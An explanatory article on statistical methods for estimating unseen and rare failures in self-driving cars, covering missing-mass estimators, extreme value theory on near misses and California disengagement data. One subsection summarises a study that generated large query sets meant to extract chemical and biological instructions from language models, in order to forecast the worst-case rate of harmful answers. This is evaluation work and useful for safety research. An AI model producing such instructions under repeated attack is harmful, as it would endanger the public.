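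The usual error is much smaller than this guarantee suggests. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) shows that the mean squared error is at most about 0.608/n for large samples, so the typical error for 200 events is at most about 5.5 percentage points. Putting the log's counts into Skorski's formula gives 4.7 points. A reasonable range for the missing mass is then 31% to 49%, or one new type every 41,000 to 65,000 miles.

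Newer guarantees are also tighter for long logs. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (Favaro and Naulet, 2023) gives a limit whose margin depends on the number of distinct types in the log. After a million encounters with β at 2, when the missing mass is 0.07%, this 95% upper limit would be about 0.13%, compared with about 1% from McAllester and Schapire's formula.

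### How fixing failures changes the counts

The estimator depends on repeated failures, which a correction loop is meant to prevent. If engineers fixed each type of failure as soon as it appeared, every event in the log would be a new type, and the estimate would be 100% no matter how safe the car had become.

The simplest of three ways to estimate the remaining risk is to use the failure rate itself. In a perfect loop every failure is of a new type, so new failures per mile measure the remaining risk. A fleet with 20 failures in its last million miles fails about once in 50,000 miles, give or take 22%. But a long counting period includes miles driven before the latest fixes, which makes the current software look worse than it is, and a short one may contain too few failures for a reliable estimate.

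Engineers can also run the original, unrepaired software on recordings of recent drives, where it will fail again on the types of failure they have since fixed. This recovers the encounters described in the previous section, including repeats. But the other road users in a recording were reacting to the new software's actions. If the old version would have braked earlier or taken another lane, the engineers need a simulator to predict how everyone else would have responded.

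The worked example uses the third option. Fixes take time to develop and test, so a fleet often drives for weeks on one version, and the log from that period still includes repeated failures. Each release starts a new log, which has to become long enough for an estimate before the next release.

### Why a heavy tail is easier to measure

An error of five percentage points does little harm when the missing mass is 40%, but it makes the estimate worthless when the true value is 0.01%. A developer deciding whether to remove the driver needs to know whether the car will fail once in a million miles or once in ten million, so the error should be small relative to the quantity being estimated. Favaro and Naulet note that even someone who always answers "zero" has an absolute error that shrinks to nothing as the data grow.

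Ohannessian and Dahleh (2012), in *Rare Probability Estimation under Regularly Varying Heavy Tails*, therefore asked when the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass tends to 1. They proved that it does when the distribution's tail follows a power law, even if only approximately. It doesn't for some geometric distributions, because even at arbitrarily large sample sizes the estimate has a fixed chance of being exactly zero when the missing mass is not.

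The estimate's relative error depends on how many failure types appear exactly once in the log. If each type is half as likely as the one before, a log contains about 1.44 such types on average, whether it has a thousand encounters or a billion, and about one log in five contains none. With β at 2, the number grows with the log, from about 70 after 10,000 encounters to about 700 after a million. The typical relative error falls from 15% to 5%.

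Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018) worked out how fast the Good–Turing estimator's relative error shrinks in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*. In the notation used here, the error falls like n^(−1/(2β)) under a power law, and no other estimator can do better across all power laws with that exponent. Good–Turing achieves this rate without being given β. The table shows the rate beside the decay rates from the previous section.

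| Spread of the failure types | Data for the next nine | Data to make the estimate ten times as precise |
|---|---|---|
| Each type half as likely as the last | 10 times as much | No amount is enough |
| Power law, β = 2 | 100 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
| Power law, β = 1.25 | 100,000 times as much | About 320 times as much |

So a heavy tail makes the unseen risk slow to remove but possible to measure. This weakens one pessimistic argument, that nobody can know anything about failures that haven't happened. A heavy tail should worry a developer most, but it also leaves plenty of evidence in the log that the work is unfinished. With a light tail the estimate is poor, but the missing mass is only around 1/n, and a developer with a million encounters may not care whether it is half or double that.

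However, the log can't prove that the tail is light. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator of the missing mass has a relative error that shrinks to zero for every distribution as the sample grows. The proof starts with types that are each half as likely as the last, then splits each of the rarer types into two, one three times as likely as the other. If the log contains one type from such a pair and nothing rarer, nobody can tell from it whether the missing type is the more likely of the two. The missing mass is 40% greater if it is, so two fleets with identical logs could have different risks.

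The error they guarantee is minute because they didn't seriously try to find the largest error they could guarantee. Favaro and Naulet prove a stronger result. For any fixed number of observations and any error margin below 100%, every estimator has distributions under which it will miss by more than that margin with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. Restricting the distributions to those with approximately power-law tails doesn't help, because such a tail can take arbitrarily long to settle into its power law. Ohannessian and Dahleh's theorem guarantees that the estimate will eventually be right, but not by any particular mileage.

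A safety case that relies on the estimate therefore needs an assumption about the tail that comes from outside the log. The assumption can be fairly mild. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that the estimator also works for many tails lighter than any power law, provided they are heavier than geometric. This essentially requires the expected number of types appearing once to grow without limit, and a developer can at least check whether it has been growing so far. Mossel and Ohannessian also show that someone who knows the tail is exactly geometric can fit its single parameter and calculate the rest.

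### Forecasting how many new types will turn up

A developer planning next year's engineering work needs to know how many new types of failure to expect. Statisticians usually introduce this problem with the example of Alexander Corbet, a naturalist who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) uses the formula that Good and Toulmin later derived to estimate the answer as 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75.

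In general, let Φᵢ be the number of types that appear i times, and let t be the amount of future data as a multiple of the past data. The forecast is:

new types = tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

The alternating signs come from a series expansion. A type with an expected count of λ so far is still unseen with probability e^(−λ) and appears in the future data with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). Multiplying these probabilities and expanding the second in powers of tλ produces terms that match the expected values of Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on.

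For the log of 200 events, the forecast for another 200 is 80 − 20 + 10 − 5 = 65 new types. If new types kept appearing in 40% of events, there would be 80. The forecast assumes that the same software keeps driving, but fixes that work perfectly don't change the number of new types, because they affect only types already on the list.

The formula fails when the forecast goes beyond a doubling of the data. For 400 more events, t is 2 and the forecast is 160 − 80 + 80 − 5,120 = −4,960 new types. Because t¹⁰ is 1,024, the five types that appeared ten times each dominate the sum, even though they have almost no bearing on the unseen types.

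Orlitsky and colleagues limit these terms by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cutoffs. They prove that this works for t up to a multiple of the logarithm of n, and that no method can go further for all distributions. A developer who goes from a thousand events to a million therefore only doubles how far ahead they can estimate, measured in multiples of the number of events already seen.

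Forecasting further ahead requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution. Under a power law, the share of distinct types that appear only once tends to 1/β, so the log gives an estimate of β. *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021) covers forecasts under such tails, and Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, finds that using this share works at least as well as a recent, more sophisticated method. In the invented log, 80 of the 115 types appear once, so β ≈ 1.44. The power law then predicts 71 new types in the next 200 events, close to the 65 from Good and Toulmin's formula, and about 456 in the next 1,800. With ten times the data, the missing mass would only halve, from 40% to 20%. Each additional nine, meaning a tenfold reduction in the missing mass, would take about 1,900 times the data.

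Such long forecasts can fail badly, and they are far less safe to use than the estimate of present risk. In the earlier mixture, 100 common types occur alongside 100,000 rare ones that share 1% of the probability. After 1,000 encounters, the fleet has encountered all the common types and about ten rare ones, each once. The Good–Turing estimate is 1%, which is correct, and Good and Toulmin's formula correctly predicts about ten new types in the next thousand encounters. But a power law fitted to the same log predicts about 96 new types by the millionth encounter, while the actual number will be about 9,500.

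Forecasting what will turn up is also easier than estimating how many types of failure exist. Eriksson treats the number of bugs in software and the number that will appear in a given period as separate problems. Efron and Thisted (1976) counted 31,534 different words in Shakespeare, of which 14,376 appear only once. They estimated that he knew at least 35,000 more and held that no upper bound was possible. Yet his works run to about 885,000 words, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next word would be new is only 1.6%. In the same way, a car could have more unknown failure types than known ones and still rarely meet any of them. This also limits Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, which needs an upper limit on the number of faults, because failure data alone can't supply that limit.

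### Evidence from fuzzing

Software testers have tried these methods on a large scale. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer feeds another program millions of random or mutated inputs and records any that cause a crash. Each input is a draw, and the types can be bugs or parts of the code that the inputs reach. Tests are quick enough that researchers can check a forecast by running the fuzzer for longer.

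If a fuzzer runs for a week without finding a bug, the count of bugs seen once is zero, so applying the estimator to bugs gives a residual risk of zero, which is not credible. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, use code coverage instead. They argue that the chance that the next input reaches new code is an upper bound on the chance that it reveals an error. There is usually enough coverage data to estimate this upper bound.

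They also found that estimators designed for independent draws substantially understate the risk in greybox fuzzing. A greybox fuzzer keeps the inputs that reached new code and mutates them further, so its chance of finding a particular bug rises as it runs. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached the target might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer. They built new estimators to correct for this bias. Developers of self-driving cars face a similar problem if they send test cars to places where earlier versions struggled, or search their recordings for odd scenes, because the failures they log then depend on how they searched as well as on what happens on the road.

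*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) measured how the number of bugs found depends on the number of machines, using more than four CPU-years of runs on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, so each additional bug might require doubling their number.

Finding one more bug per doubling of the tests is the geometric case of the previous section, in which ten times the tests still cut the risk tenfold, so it doesn't prove that testing stops working. Bugs take many tests to find because the testers have made them rare. Under a power law, new bugs would be much easier to find, but the program would be getting safer more slowly.

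A low estimate of unseen failures is reassuring only for users whose inputs resemble the tests. An attacker deliberately looks for rare inputs and may need only one undiscovered bug. Most road users are not trying to make a car fail, so how often a situation occurs is a better guide to risk on the road than in computer security.

### Unknown unsafe scenarios

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the standard that most directly addresses unseen failures in driving. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for instance because low sun degrades a camera's image or the software misreads a scene. It divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to make known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

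The missing mass measures this remaining risk. If the types in the log are hazardous scenarios, the Good–Turing estimate is the estimated chance that the next hazardous event is of an unknown type. Multiplying it by the number of hazardous events per mile gives an estimated rate of unknown hazards. A list of tested scenarios, however long, can't provide this rate because it contains no information about how often untested scenarios occur.

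*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt, Holzmüller and Pretschner, 2019) treats the collection of scenario types as a coupon collector's problem, in which someone draws cards at random until they own every card in a set. With 1,000 equally likely types, this takes about 7,500 draws on average. It takes longer when some types are rarer than others, and the wait depends mostly on the rarest. A type that occurs once in 10 billion miles can keep a collection incomplete for decades while adding almost nothing to the missing mass, which is the probability that the next scenario is of a type not yet seen.

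Scenario types also differ from failure types. A catalog may list "a car cuts in on the motorway" as one entry, but a system may handle a thousand such cut-ins and then fail when the car is towing a mirror-polished tank. Covering the whole catalog doesn't rule out that failure. Scenario coverage can bound the unseen failures, as code coverage does in fuzzing, but only if the types are fine enough that every new failure occurs in a new scenario type.

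### Where the estimate can go wrong

Everything so far assumes that the events are independent draws, but events on the road come in clusters. A burst water main may affect forty robotaxis in one afternoon and none for the rest of the year. Clustering usually makes the estimate too low, because it turns types that would have appeared once into repeats. If three cars from the same fleet passed every odd scene and each logged it, no type would appear only once and the estimate would be zero, although the missing mass would be as large as before.

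Ecologists have the same problem when, in Eriksson's example, divers report the tropical fish they saw and several may have seen the same one. The remedy is to count by day or place, recording only whether each type appeared. Events within a day can then depend on one another in any way, as long as the days are independent. If 60 failure types each appear on exactly one day of a 100-day log, the fleet should meet about 0.6 new types a day. Eriksson proves that Good and Toulmin's forecast remains about as accurate when the number of types per day or place is limited, but constructing proper prediction intervals in this case is still an open problem.

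Eriksson imagines that all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either every species or none, and no forecast is possible. A robotaxi company that expands from Phoenix to a city with trams, or where traffic keeps to the left, may face a similar problem, because its Phoenix log can only be used to estimate unseen failures in Phoenix.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If the engineers sorting the 200 events treated the same mistake in rain and in sunshine as two types, they might find 150 types that appear only once, and the estimate would rise to 75%. If they used ten broad headings such as "pedestrians" and "signs", no type would appear only once, and the estimate would fall to zero. Both estimates would be calculated correctly, but with different definitions of a type, so a developer who wanted a low estimate could get one by choosing broad headings.

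The definition used here, that one fix could cover all the situations in a type, leaves less room for choice. Engineers can fix one event and replay the others in a simulator, and those that the fix resolves belong to the same type. The counts are therefore reliable only after the repair, and they depend on the repair method. A retrained network that generalizes better would merge many types into one, and the estimate for the same 200 events would fall.

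The hardest assumption to check is that someone noticed the failures. If the loop misses half of all events at random, the 40% in the example is still about right, but new types occur twice as often per mile as the log indicates. The error is worse if the loop misses certain types entirely. For example, the monitoring might flag only hard braking and contact, while the car regularly passes cyclists too closely without doing either. Those passes never enter the log, so they count toward neither the types that appear once nor the total. The estimate therefore covers only failures that the loop would detect if they occurred. More counting within the log can't correct this, so engineers would have to check a random sample of apparently uneventful driving.

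Even a complete log can only help estimate how likely a new failure is, not how severe it would be. A car that stops needlessly for a plastic bag and one that fails to see a child each add one event to the count. If the rare types of failure are also the more dangerous ones, a missing mass of 1% could account for most of the remaining harm.

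## Predicting crashes from near misses with extreme value theory

How many ways a system can fail is a separate statistical question from how severe a failure can get. Severity is a single measured quantity, such as the speed of an impact, and the question is how far it can go beyond anything yet recorded. The distribution of failure types can have a heavy tail when the distribution of severity does not, and vice versa. A robotaxi with 100,000 rare failure types, each of which only scratches a bumper, has a heavy tail of types but a light tail of severity. A river has one failure type, flooding, but its worst flood in a century may be several times as large as its worst in a decade.

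A developer can use extreme value theory to estimate a crash rate from a log that contains no crashes, provided that near misses happen often enough to measure and that crashes are the extreme end of the same scale. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) makes the second assumption explicit by treating collisions as the most extreme traffic conflicts.

### Block maxima and peaks over threshold

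In *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung (2017) explains the theory with an example from coastal defense. Engineers have ten years of sea-level readings and must build a wall for the next hundred. With the block maxima method, they take the highest level in each year and fit a standard distribution to those ten numbers. If the two worst storms came in the same year, they discard the lower of the two levels.

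With the peaks over threshold method, they choose a high level and keep every peak above it. This wastes less data, so it suits cars, whose sensors take readings many times a second. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which the peaks exceed a high threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

chance that an excess is larger than x = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape parameter ξ sets how quickly larger ones become rarer. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), so the chance of an excess larger than x falls exponentially. If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law, and at ξ = 1 or more the average excess is infinite, as it was for the fire insurer discussed earlier. The shape parameter ξ describes the sizes of one quantity, while the tail exponent β describes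 how common different failure types are, so you can't work out one from the other.

A low threshold includes ordinary driving that doesn't follow the formula, and a high one leaves few peaks to fit, so analysts usually look for the lowest threshold above which the estimate of ξ stays steady.

### A worked example

Suppose a vehicle comes within 1 second of a collision once per 1,000 miles. The excess is how far the time to collision drops below 1 second, so a closest approach of 0.3 seconds has an excess of 0.7 seconds and a crash has an excess of 1 second. With a scale of 0.2 seconds and a shape of ξ, the chance that a near miss turns into a crash is (1 + 5ξ)^(−1/ξ).

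| Shape ξ | Near misses that become crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | none | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 |
| 0 | 1 in 148 | about 7 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 58 | about 17 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 32 | about 31 |

Raising ξ from −0.1 to 0.1 multiplies the predicted crash rate by 18 but barely changes the predictions for the near misses that make up most of the log. The predicted share with an excess above 0.2 seconds is 35% at ξ = −0.1, 37% at zero and 39% at 0.1. The predictions diverge only at larger excesses, where the log has few or no observations.

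In large samples, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of near misses. After 100,000 miles the vehicle has had about 100 near misses, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.2. If the estimate of ξ is zero, that margin includes every row of the table, from no crashes to 31 per million miles. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 takes about 400 near misses, or 400,000 miles, and reducing it to ±0.01 takes about 40 million miles.

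The developer has to estimate σ from the same data, though the errors in the two estimates partly cancel. If ξ is really zero, estimating the crash rate to within a factor of two takes about 650,000 miles. Counting crashes would take about 1.2 million miles, so the theory doesn't save much driving for a car that crashes this often. If σ were 0.1 seconds, the car would crash once in 22 million miles. The same precision would then take about 14 million miles using near misses and about 176 million using crash counts. The saving grows as crashes become rarer, but the estimate then relies on the formula holding further beyond the data.

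### Checking predictions against crash counts

In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) tested the method on right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights. They observed traffic for eight hours at each of 12 sites and measured how soon one vehicle reached a spot that another had just left. Their estimates fell within the range implied by past crash counts at only seven of the 12 sites, but eight hours of traffic gives a very noisy estimate. In a simulation, three to six weeks of observation gave estimates as precise as those from four years of crash counts.

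Earlier studies of traffic conflicts estimated crashes by multiplying the number of conflicts by a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), Songchitruksa and Tarko removed the need for that ratio and for crash records by estimating the risk from how close the vehicles came to colliding.

*TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018) reviews several later attempts, which had mixed results. In a driving simulator, people made nearly 1,300 overtaking maneuvers and had nine collisions, and a model fitted to the other maneuvers predicted about that many. On one stretch of road, a model predicted 12 road departures a year, while departures led to 1.8 crashes a year. A car can leave the road without crashing, so the model's error may be smaller than these figures suggest.

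The worst result came from a study of 100 instrumented cars, where the model underestimated the number of rear-end crashes by a factor of 175. The study recorded 14 such crashes and 384 near misses, but radar problems left only 29 near misses usable. Nearly all the crashes happened in slow-moving traffic, while the near misses happened in free-flowing traffic, so the near misses were not milder versions of the same crashes.

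Researchers have nonetheless widely adopted the method. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* compares the block and threshold methods on 4,189 lane changes. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies the threshold method to simulated traffic and cites studies in which extreme value models predicted crash frequency better than regression did. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues used sensor data from automated vehicles to estimate crash risk in real time on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

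### How the near-miss measure changes the answer

The most detailed test for automated driving comes from a Swedish project involving Volvo Cars. Nilsson and colleagues analyzed 250,000 km driven by test drivers, mostly in Germany and Sweden. They used human driving so that they could check their estimates against human crash statistics. The analysis covered only rear-end collisions. From German records, they calculated that an average driver runs into the car in front about once in 3.85 million km.

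They tried two measures on the same drives. The first was time to collision, as in the worked example. The fitted ξ was between −0.17 and −0.19, which put the ceiling short of contact. Even the pessimistic end of the confidence interval implied that these drivers would never rear-end anyone.

The second measure was the brake threat number, the braking needed to avoid hitting the car ahead divided by the hardest braking possible. At 1, braking can no longer prevent the collision. With this measure, the confidence intervals included the German figure.

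The two measures disagree because time to collision does not account for speed. Two seconds is plenty of time to stop from walking pace but not from motorway speed. Most of the 1,000 most extreme values of time to collision came from driving below 36 km/h, whereas almost none of the most extreme brake threat numbers did. A log of short times to collision therefore mixes trivial events with dangerous ones, and the extrapolation gives both the same weight.

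Even with the better measure, the answer depended heavily on the threshold.

| Brake threat threshold | Estimated distance between rear-end collisions |
|---|---|
| 0.206 | 1.5 million km |
| 0.26 | 5.7 million km |
| 0.351 | over 10 billion km |

All three thresholds passed the researchers' stability checks, but the lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of more than 6,000. The German figure fits within all three intervals mainly because they are so wide. The researchers suspect that the tail contains two kinds of behavior. Trained drivers seem to handle serious situations better than their handling of moderate ones would suggest, so the hardest braking events cluster well short of the limit.

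More data doesn't solve this problem by itself. In another analysis of the same drives, a high threshold left 176 peaks and gave ξ = −0.09, with an upper confidence limit 0.14 above the estimate. A lower threshold left 5,429 peaks and gave ξ = 0.10, with an upper limit only 0.02 above the estimate. The second estimate is much more precise, but it mostly reflects moderate braking and fits the most extreme events poorly.

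Nilsson and colleagues conclude that the method needs 45 times less driving than waiting for crashes. Using the high threshold, they could state with 95% confidence from 250,000 km of driving that the distance between collisions was above 3.74 million km. Otherwise, showing this would take 11.2 million km of driving with no crash. With the low threshold, whose estimate was much closer to the crash statistics, the confidence limit is 1.22 million km, and the method still needs about 15 times less driving. Nobody could have known from the near misses alone which threshold to trust.

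Volvo has kept working on the idea. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) apply the brake threat number to the company's field data, choose the threshold using several criteria at once, and estimate the mean time between failures.

The method could also shorten each cycle of the correction loop. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposes monitoring a fleet's near misses after each release and withdrawing the software if the predicted crash rate is too high. In simulation, this detected unsafe software much sooner than counting crashes did. The choice of measure mattered here too. The usual brake threat number is calculated by assuming that the other car's acceleration stays constant. Calculating it afterwards from what the other car actually did gave a quarter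 as many failures.

### Rare behaviors of language models

A language model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a harmful request that it refuses once might succeed on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the probability that a query produces the bad behavior as their equivalent of a near miss. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 looks safe if someone tries it once, but it is closer to failure than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

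The method uses a small test to predict how dangerous the worst query in a large deployment would be. It converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and assumes that the scores have a Gumbel tail (ξ = 0). The score of the worst query in n then rises linearly with log n. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the size of the deployment. Fixing ξ in advance avoids estimating it, but causes a systematic error if the true tail has another shape.

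For 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers generated large sets of queries meant to extract instructions and measured how likely four Anthropic models were to give a particular harmful answer. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce that answer. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a model that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

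Other forecasts did better. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also used tests of 1,000 queries to predict the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. In a smaller experiment closer to real misuse, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

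These tests are stricter than most of the traffic studies, because Jones and colleagues could run the larger set of queries and see what happened. But they drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and they note that real attackers adapt to the model and users find new applications. They also never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, while real deployments handle billions of queries. They expect the line to extend to that scale, but the brake data are a reason for caution, because the shape of their tail changed toward the extreme end.

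### Crashes that no near miss precedes

The main objection to predicting crashes this way is that a car reacts only to what it perceives. If it detects a pedestrian late, it brakes hard and the log records a near miss. If it doesn't detect the pedestrian at all, it drives on as normal, and a threat measure calculated from its own sensors stays at zero. The log then shows ordinary driving until the impact, so this crash is not an extreme value of anything the car was measuring.

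Extrapolation also requires a process smooth enough that the observed extremes are a guide to the unobserved ones, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* points out. That condition fails when the car doesn't perceive an object. Suppose the car in the worked example has ξ = −0.1, which implies one crash per million miles, and also hits unperceived objects three times per million miles. A 400,000-mile test has a 30% chance of including none of those additional crashes. The developer would then report a quarter of the true crash rate, and a better estimate of ξ wouldn't reveal the mistake.

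Nilsson and colleagues accept that their method covers only causes that show up in the threat measure, such as small safety margins, inattention or late detection of an object. It misses a human driver's heart attack, and also the failure of one computer in a car that has a backup, since the car drives normally until the backup fails too. They would test for such causes separately and show that each is rare enough.

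The objection is weaker if something other than the car's live perception measures the near misses. A car that fails to see pedestrians still won't hit most of them, because they will be a few meters to one side or will jump back, and a roadside camera would record those escapes as near misses. Better software run later on the car's own recordings might also detect them, provided the sensors picked the person up at all. Songchitruksa and Tarko's measure was of this kind, because it used the vehicles' paths and didn't require anyone to have braked. Åsljung likewise recommends measures that register a threat from every cause of failure, but his own studies cover only collisions with other vehicles.

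Outside measurement has limits too. Cameras cover few roads, and recordings don't help if the original sensors were blinded. The worst crashes may also differ in kind from near misses. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* finds near misses useful for modeling events of moderate and high severity but leaves their validity for extreme crashes to future research.

Engineers can create dangerous situations in simulation instead of waiting for them to happen. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method that searches for the conditions under which a system fails, tests those heavily, and weights the results by how often the conditions occur in normal operation. This gives an upper bound on the failure rate without extending a curve beyond the data. The bound holds only if the simulator is realistic. For example, a simulator that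 leaves out mirror-polished tanks can't show that a car fails to detect them.

Extreme value theory also doesn't solve the problem of unseen failure types. The total crash rate is the sum, over all types, of each type's rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that one of them becomes a crash. A type with no near misses in the log adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is. The Good–Turing estimator estimates the total probability of such types.

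Near misses can still speed up the search for new kinds of surprise. Suppose that every surprise in Koopman's scenario, which has 100,000 kinds, is a crash, and that one near miss in 148 ends in a crash, as at ξ = 0 in the worked example. A billion miles of testing would then reveal only 1% of the kinds through crashes, but about 77% through near misses. Engineers could fix most of the kinds before they caused a crash. For kinds that the car doesn't perceive and nobody else records, the figure would remain 1%.

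## What disengagement records from self-driving tests show

Safety drivers take over from self-driving cars far more often than the cars crash, and usually well before a collision would happen. Takeover records can therefore show a trend years before crash records could. California collected takeover records from 2014 until it changed its rules in April 2026, and Waymo's figures cover nearly the whole period. They show large early gains, then a long stretch with no clear trend, and they are much harder to interpret than they look.

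### What California asked companies to report

Under the old rules, a disengagement occurred when the system or the safety driver switched off automated driving because the technology had failed or safety required the driver to take control immediately. Each year, companies sent the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a list of these events and the miles driven.

Each company decided for itself when safety had required a takeover. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) gives the example of a driver who takes over when, according to a later simulation, the car would have coped. Some companies report such an event and others leave it out. The choice matters because companies train safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, as Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, explains in Robohub's *What do California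 disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). A single entry could record a takeover by a nervous driver, a brief drift out of an empty lane or a narrowly avoided death.

California's disengagement records exclude simulation, private roads, other states, systems below level 3, and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The exclusion of driving under deployment permits became the most important. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Its disengagement rates for 2023 and 2025 are based on a combined 7 million miles.

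### The figures from 2015 to 2025

The table gives average miles per disengagement, with the number of disengagements in brackets where known. Reporting years end in November, and the first began in September 2014. The figures for 2015 and 2016 come mainly from *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018). Those for 2017 to 2020 come from *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust* (Crowe, 2019) and *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). The 2023 figures are from The Robot Report, and those for 2024 and 2025 are DMV data published in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*.

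| Year | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Nuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 (341) | 2 (135) | – | – |
| 2016 | 5,128 (124) | 65 (149) | – | – |
| 2017 | 5,596 (63) | 1,254 | 283 | – |
| 2018 | 11,017 (114) | 5,205 (86) | 1,923 (16) | 1,028 (24) |
| 2019 | 13,219 (110) | 12,221 (68) | 1,596 (42) | 2,022 |
| 2020 | 29,945 (21) | 28,520 (27) | 1,627 (63) | 5,034 (11) |
| 2021 | 7,000–8,000 (about 300) | – | – | – |
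| 2023 | 17,311 (212) | none reported | 177,602 (4) | – |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 2,044 (103) |
| 2025 | 19,234 (174) | – | 60,682 (20) | 646 (244) |

Published figures for Waymo's 2021 rate differ, but the fall is clear. The research firm IDTechEx reported that Waymo dropped to seventh place that year. For 2024, Consumer Watchdog says only that Waymo and Zoox both did worse than in 2025.

Some of these averages are based on very few events. Zoox had 20 disengagements in 1.2 million miles. If disengagements are independent and happen at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for its true average is about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. For 2023, when it had four, the interval is about 69,000 to 650,000. The two ranges overlap, so the fall in the recorded average from 177,602 miles to 60,682 is weak evidence that the cars got worse.

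Even these ranges are probably too narrow. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that failure counts from real use can be overdispersed, meaning they vary more than counts of independent events would, for instance because failures cluster. If the variance were four times that of independent events, Zoox's range for 2025 would widen to roughly 25,000 to 146,000 miles.

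The averages also depend on which miles are counted. Waymo's 2023 average of 17,311 miles per disengagement is the 3.67 million miles it drove with a safety driver divided by its 212 disengagements. It also tested for 1.19 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and including those would raise the average to about 22,900.

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reported no disengagements for 2023, in more than 2.6 million test miles. The Robot Report found no explanation for the zero. In October of that year, another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked the company's permit amid claims that it had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human. The zero can't mean that the cars had stopped failing, but a ranking by miles per disengagement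 would have put Cruise first.

### Exponential decay, a power law or a plateau

Up to 2020, Waymo's disengagement rate appears to fall exponentially. The average distance between disengagements grew 24-fold in about five years, doubling roughly every 13 months. If this had continued, the average would have reached about 720,000 miles by 2025, which is 37 times the actual figure.

A power law can fit the slowdown, but its exponent depends on the starting year. Between the first report and 2025, Waymo's average rose 15-fold while its total test mileage with safety drivers in California rose at least 33-fold. On that basis, each additional nine takes at least 19 times the data, which lies between the geometric case and a power law with β = 2. From 2018 to 2025, the average rose by only 75% while the mileage rose at least fivefold, so each additional nine takes at least 950 times the data, as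 it would with β at about 1.5. From 2020 to 2025, the average did not improve, which could be read as a plateau.

Chance explains part of the 2020 peak. Waymo had only 21 disengagements that year because the pandemic cut its driving to less than half the 2019 distance. So few disengagements are compatible with a true average as low as 19,600 miles per disengagement. The 174 disengagements in 2025 are compatible with an average anywhere from 16,600 to 22,400 miles, so the true averages for the two years might be the same. But chance can't explain the lower average in 2021, when Waymo had about 300 disengagements.

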